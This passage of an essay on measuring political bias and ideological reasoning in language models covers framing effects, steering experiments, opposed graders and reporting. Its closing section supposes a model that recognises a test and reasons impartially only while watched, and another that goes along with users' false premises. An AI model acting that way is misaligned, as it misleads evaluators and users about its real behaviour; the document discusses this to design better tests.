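Existing trials with models test only parts of this. Pihulski and Kocoń (2025), in *Language, Culture, and Ideology*, asked models to judge 297 election tweets as four imagined people might, from far right to progressive left. Two large models that reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, clearly distinguished the far right from the progressive left, with correlations between the two sets of verdicts ranging from −0.37 to 0.01. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first, gave much more similar verdicts for all four people. But no real conservatives or progressives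 checked the answers, so the models could have produced this separation by using crude stereotypes instead of representing each group's views accurately.

*Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) used real people's survey answers. On data from smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, a small Llama model reproduced the opinions of left-wing respondents better than those of centrist or right-wing ones. The model's own political lean could explain this, or right-wing profiles may be harder to learn from the survey. Some models also argued in line with a person's views on one topic but not on others, an inconsistency that believers would probably notice in an hour's questioning.

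Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists passing the ideological Turing test as one of the company's aims for Claude. The main grader in its evaluation was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models being tested, so the evaluation didn't establish whether people who hold each view would accept Claude's account of it.

A model could pass Caplan's test by copying a group's favourite phrases. The readers should therefore ask about cases the group hasn't discussed, such as who should control a floating harbour that two rival fishing villages built together. They should also say whether they would accept the model's reasons, since a model that passes as a libertarian might still give poor libertarian arguments. If the model refuses to argue for a view, the tester can ask it to describe how a supporter would argue.

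### Loaded wording and ideological mimicry

The way someone asks a question can reveal which answer they want. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested how far this changes the political positions of ten language models. They used ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, with questions from national election surveys as a baseline. They then made three kinds of change:

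- **Terms:** One version of a question might mention "undocumented migrants" and the other "illegal immigrants".
- **Premises:** One version might begin with immigrants' contribution to economic growth and the other with pressure on public services.
- **Information about the user:** The researchers described the user's politics, race, gender, age and education but kept the question the same.

The models chose answers on a five-point scale. In the tests that changed a term or premise, they also wrote free-text answers, which three of the ten models scored. Across all ten models, switching between opposed terms moved the average position by 0.74 points, and switching between opposed premises moved it by 1.14. Describing the user as liberal instead of conservative shifted answers by 0.61 to 1.48 points in the eight models tested. The user's race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects.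 Macmillan-Scott and colleagues call a shift towards the politics of the prompt *ideological mimicry*.

Changing only the contested terms reversed the model's position in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models (those that anyone can download) and 4.2% for the three closed ones. The closed models differed widely on multiple-choice questions, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9%.

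The direction of these effects is well supported. When the researchers used each grader's scores separately, all 60 free-text effects across the ten models were positive and significant. The rate of reversals is less certain. For the open-weight models' free-text answers, it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the grader. Each test was a single exchange in English, so the effects might grow or fade in a longer conversation.

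A model may reasonably change its opinion when a question is reworded, because "illegal" and "undocumented" have different implications and a premise can contain an argument. To test capability, the examiner should therefore put loaded wording around a question with a fixed answer. One user might ask whether a table shows that a "commonsense safety law" worked, and another whether the same table shows that a "gun-grabbing law" did. The wording doesn't change the numbers, so a model that changes its conclusion has made a mistake.

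*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) comes close to such a test by using questions that took false claims about German political parties for granted. Even when OpenAI's GPT model had strong knowledge of the facts, it rejected only 57% of the false claims about the far-right AfD, its highest rate for any party, and 52% of those about the left-wing Die Linke. Testers should therefore also ask about each fact directly. Otherwise they may mistake a failure to correct the user for ignorance, or a difference in rejection rates between parties for a difference in knowledge.

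### Steering the same model in opposite directions

A score gap on matched items might mean only that the items favouring one side are easier. Testers can check this by steering two copies of a model towards opposite ideologies and giving both the whole test. Graham and colleagues did this with economic ideology and found almost no difference in school mathematics. Using this check on matched items and harder reasoning is still a proposal.

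| | Items favouring the left | Items favouring the right | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-steered copy | 88% | 76% | 12 points | 82% |
| Right-steered copy | 78% | 84% | −6 points | 81% |

Here a positive gap means a better score on the items that favour the left. If the two copies are equally strongly steered, the results separate into two parts:

difference in item difficulty = (12 + (−6)) ÷ 2 = 3 points

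effect of ideology = (12 − (−6)) ÷ 2 = 9 points

The items favouring the left are about 3 points easier, and each copy's ideology shifts its gap by about 9 points in that ideology's direction. Neither effect would have been visible from the averages alone, because they are similar.

Equal steering is hard to achieve. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) fine-tuned older models on politically slanted answers about one subject and tested them on other subjects. After left-leaning training on guns, the models gave left-leaning answers with a probability of 0.98 on guns and 0.94 on gender. After right-leaning training on guns, they gave right-leaning answers with a probability of 0.88 on guns but only 0.18 on gender. Two copies like these are steered unequally, so the calculation above would misjudge the effect of ideology on questions about gender.

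Testers should therefore measure each copy's expressed views before comparing their scores. *Political Plasticity* (2026) used prompts to push models left or right and recorded how much their probability of answering "yes" to political questions differed between the two. Testers could adjust the steering strength until both copies had moved equally far from the original. Outsiders may have to rely on prompts if a developer doesn't let them fine-tune its model.

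A finding of "no significant difference" is also weak evidence that a score has stayed the same. If each copy answers 800 items and gets about 80% right, the standard error of the difference is 2 points, assuming independent answers, so a real loss of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. The testers should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, then collect enough answers to rule out a loss of that size.

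### Opposed graders and a program that recites doctrine

Some reasoning is hard to test without essays, and both human and model graders can favour conclusions they agree with. One proposed remedy is to have two groups with opposing views mark every essay without knowing who wrote it. Both groups assess whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether the essay answers the strongest objection. The essay receives the lower of the two groups' average marks.

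Each essay's score should be the lowest mark it gets from any group of graders. If union officials give an essay on a rail strike 9 out of 10 and the owners of shops near the station give it 4, it scores 4, while an essay that gets 7 from both groups scores 7. This removes the advantage of pleasing one side, but it could reward vague essays that offend nobody, so the question should require a definite conclusion. Graders may also guess the writer's politics from the essay, so each group should mark some equally well-argued essays from both sides. If the shop owners consistently give lower marks to the essays that support the strike, the testers can use the difference to measure their bias.

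Graders can agree with each other and still mark the wrong thing. In Anthropic's evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of responses was even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A grader needs to check that a response completes the task before judging its tone.

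The test itself also needs testing. The designers should write a simple program that searches a party's published doctrine and always gives the approved answer. On matched items with two options, it gets every item right on the party's side and every item wrong on the other, for an average of 50%. A correction for guessing turns that into zero:

corrected score = (share correct − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance)

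The contrarian from the fishing cooperative would also score zero if it always chose the answer the doctrine rejects. But if the doctrine's answer were correct on 70% of the items, the reciting program would get 70% right and have a corrected score of 40%. The designers would then know, before testing any real model, that reciting the doctrine raises scores on their test.

Testers can mark more strictly by giving credit only when a model gets both items in a pair right. The reciting program then scores zero without any correction, though a random guesser would still get about 25% of the pairs right. Model A from the earlier example would get between 60% and 70% of its pairs right, and model B between 62% and 80%, depending on how often each model missed both items in the same pair.

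A crude reciting program could fail for the wrong reason, such as not recognising a paraphrase. The party's supporters should be allowed to improve it, as long as they add no ability to reason about new cases. If their best version still scores near zero, a high score by the system being tested is much harder to dismiss as recitation.

### Reporting capability and values separately

The final report should show what a model can do and what it tends to say, without combining them into one number. Developers already publish evaluations of political bias that could supply some of the results on what a model tends to say.

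OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, where lower was better, on five faults that included presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, and charged liberal wording had a larger effect than charged conservative wording. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors.

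Anthropic's evaluation used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. The grader checked whether the two responses in each pair were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic reported separately how often models acknowledged opposing views (46% for Opus 4.1) and how often they refused (5% for Opus 4.1).

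These evaluations are useful, but both companies judged their own models by standards they had set themselves. Even-handedness also isn't the same as accuracy. A model that wrote two equally bad essays could get full marks for even-handedness, while one that correctly explained that the evidence favoured one side might lose marks. A later Anthropic system card (the document that accompanies a model's release) puts political bias and even-handedness in a separate section from cyber capability, which is better than giving a combined score for being "intelligent and aligned".

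Researchers outside AI companies have tried to place models on political scales. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with American voters, setting 0 at the average strong Democrat and 1 at the average strong Republican. This scale is easier to interpret than an abstract bias score, but it makes little sense for a dispute in Kenya or Japan.

The choice of questions can affect the result even within one country. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared eight models with Swiss political parties, using both the smartvote questionnaire and real referendum questions, and concluded that measured bias depends on the instrument. A capability report should therefore name the instrument behind every claim about values, and preferably use more than one.

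The report should also identify which system produced each answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's own apps had the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer some flagged prompts in Fable 5's place. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log. Testers who didn't check that log could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. Evaluators who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal instead, unless they had set up a fallback.

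A useful report on model A would include its 80% average, its 20-point gap, its refusal rate and its positions on at least two political scales. Readers could then decide how much each result mattered for their purpose. A political party might prefer A because of the model's views, but it couldn't present that preference as evidence that A was more intelligent.

### Imperfect matches, leaked items and recognised tests

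Two questions that use the same arithmetic can differ in difficulty because one resembles more of the model's training data. Opposite steering can correct for an average difference between the two sides, but it won't identify every bad pair. Some questions have no fair match. If a government denies a well-documented famine, testers can't write an equally truthful question whose correct answer is that the famine never happened. They should keep the factual question, cite the evidence for its answer, and report it separately from the matched items, because forcing a match could make a false claim look like a difference in values.

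Published items soon lose their value because, as Ng points out, developers end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly. A developer could also generate thousands of tables like Kahan's and train a model to compare the percentages, which would eliminate the gap on that kind of question but perhaps not on others. Testers should keep most items private, replace them regularly and vary the type of reasoning. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find biased questions, so reviewers from opposed groups should inspect the private items under a confidentiality agreement.

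A model may also recognise the test. Gemini 3 supplied the colours of ARC's puzzles although nobody had told it where the puzzles came from, and paired political questions could become just as familiar. A model that recognised them might reason impartially during the test and follow its party's line otherwise. Testers could hide some matched items in ordinary work, such as a table in a long report on a town's budget, and compare the results. If the gap between matched items were 2 points on the obvious test and 15 points in the budget report, the 2-point gap would be a poor guide to the model's behaviour in ordinary use. If both gaps were small, the model might be impartial, or it might have recognised the budget report as a test too.
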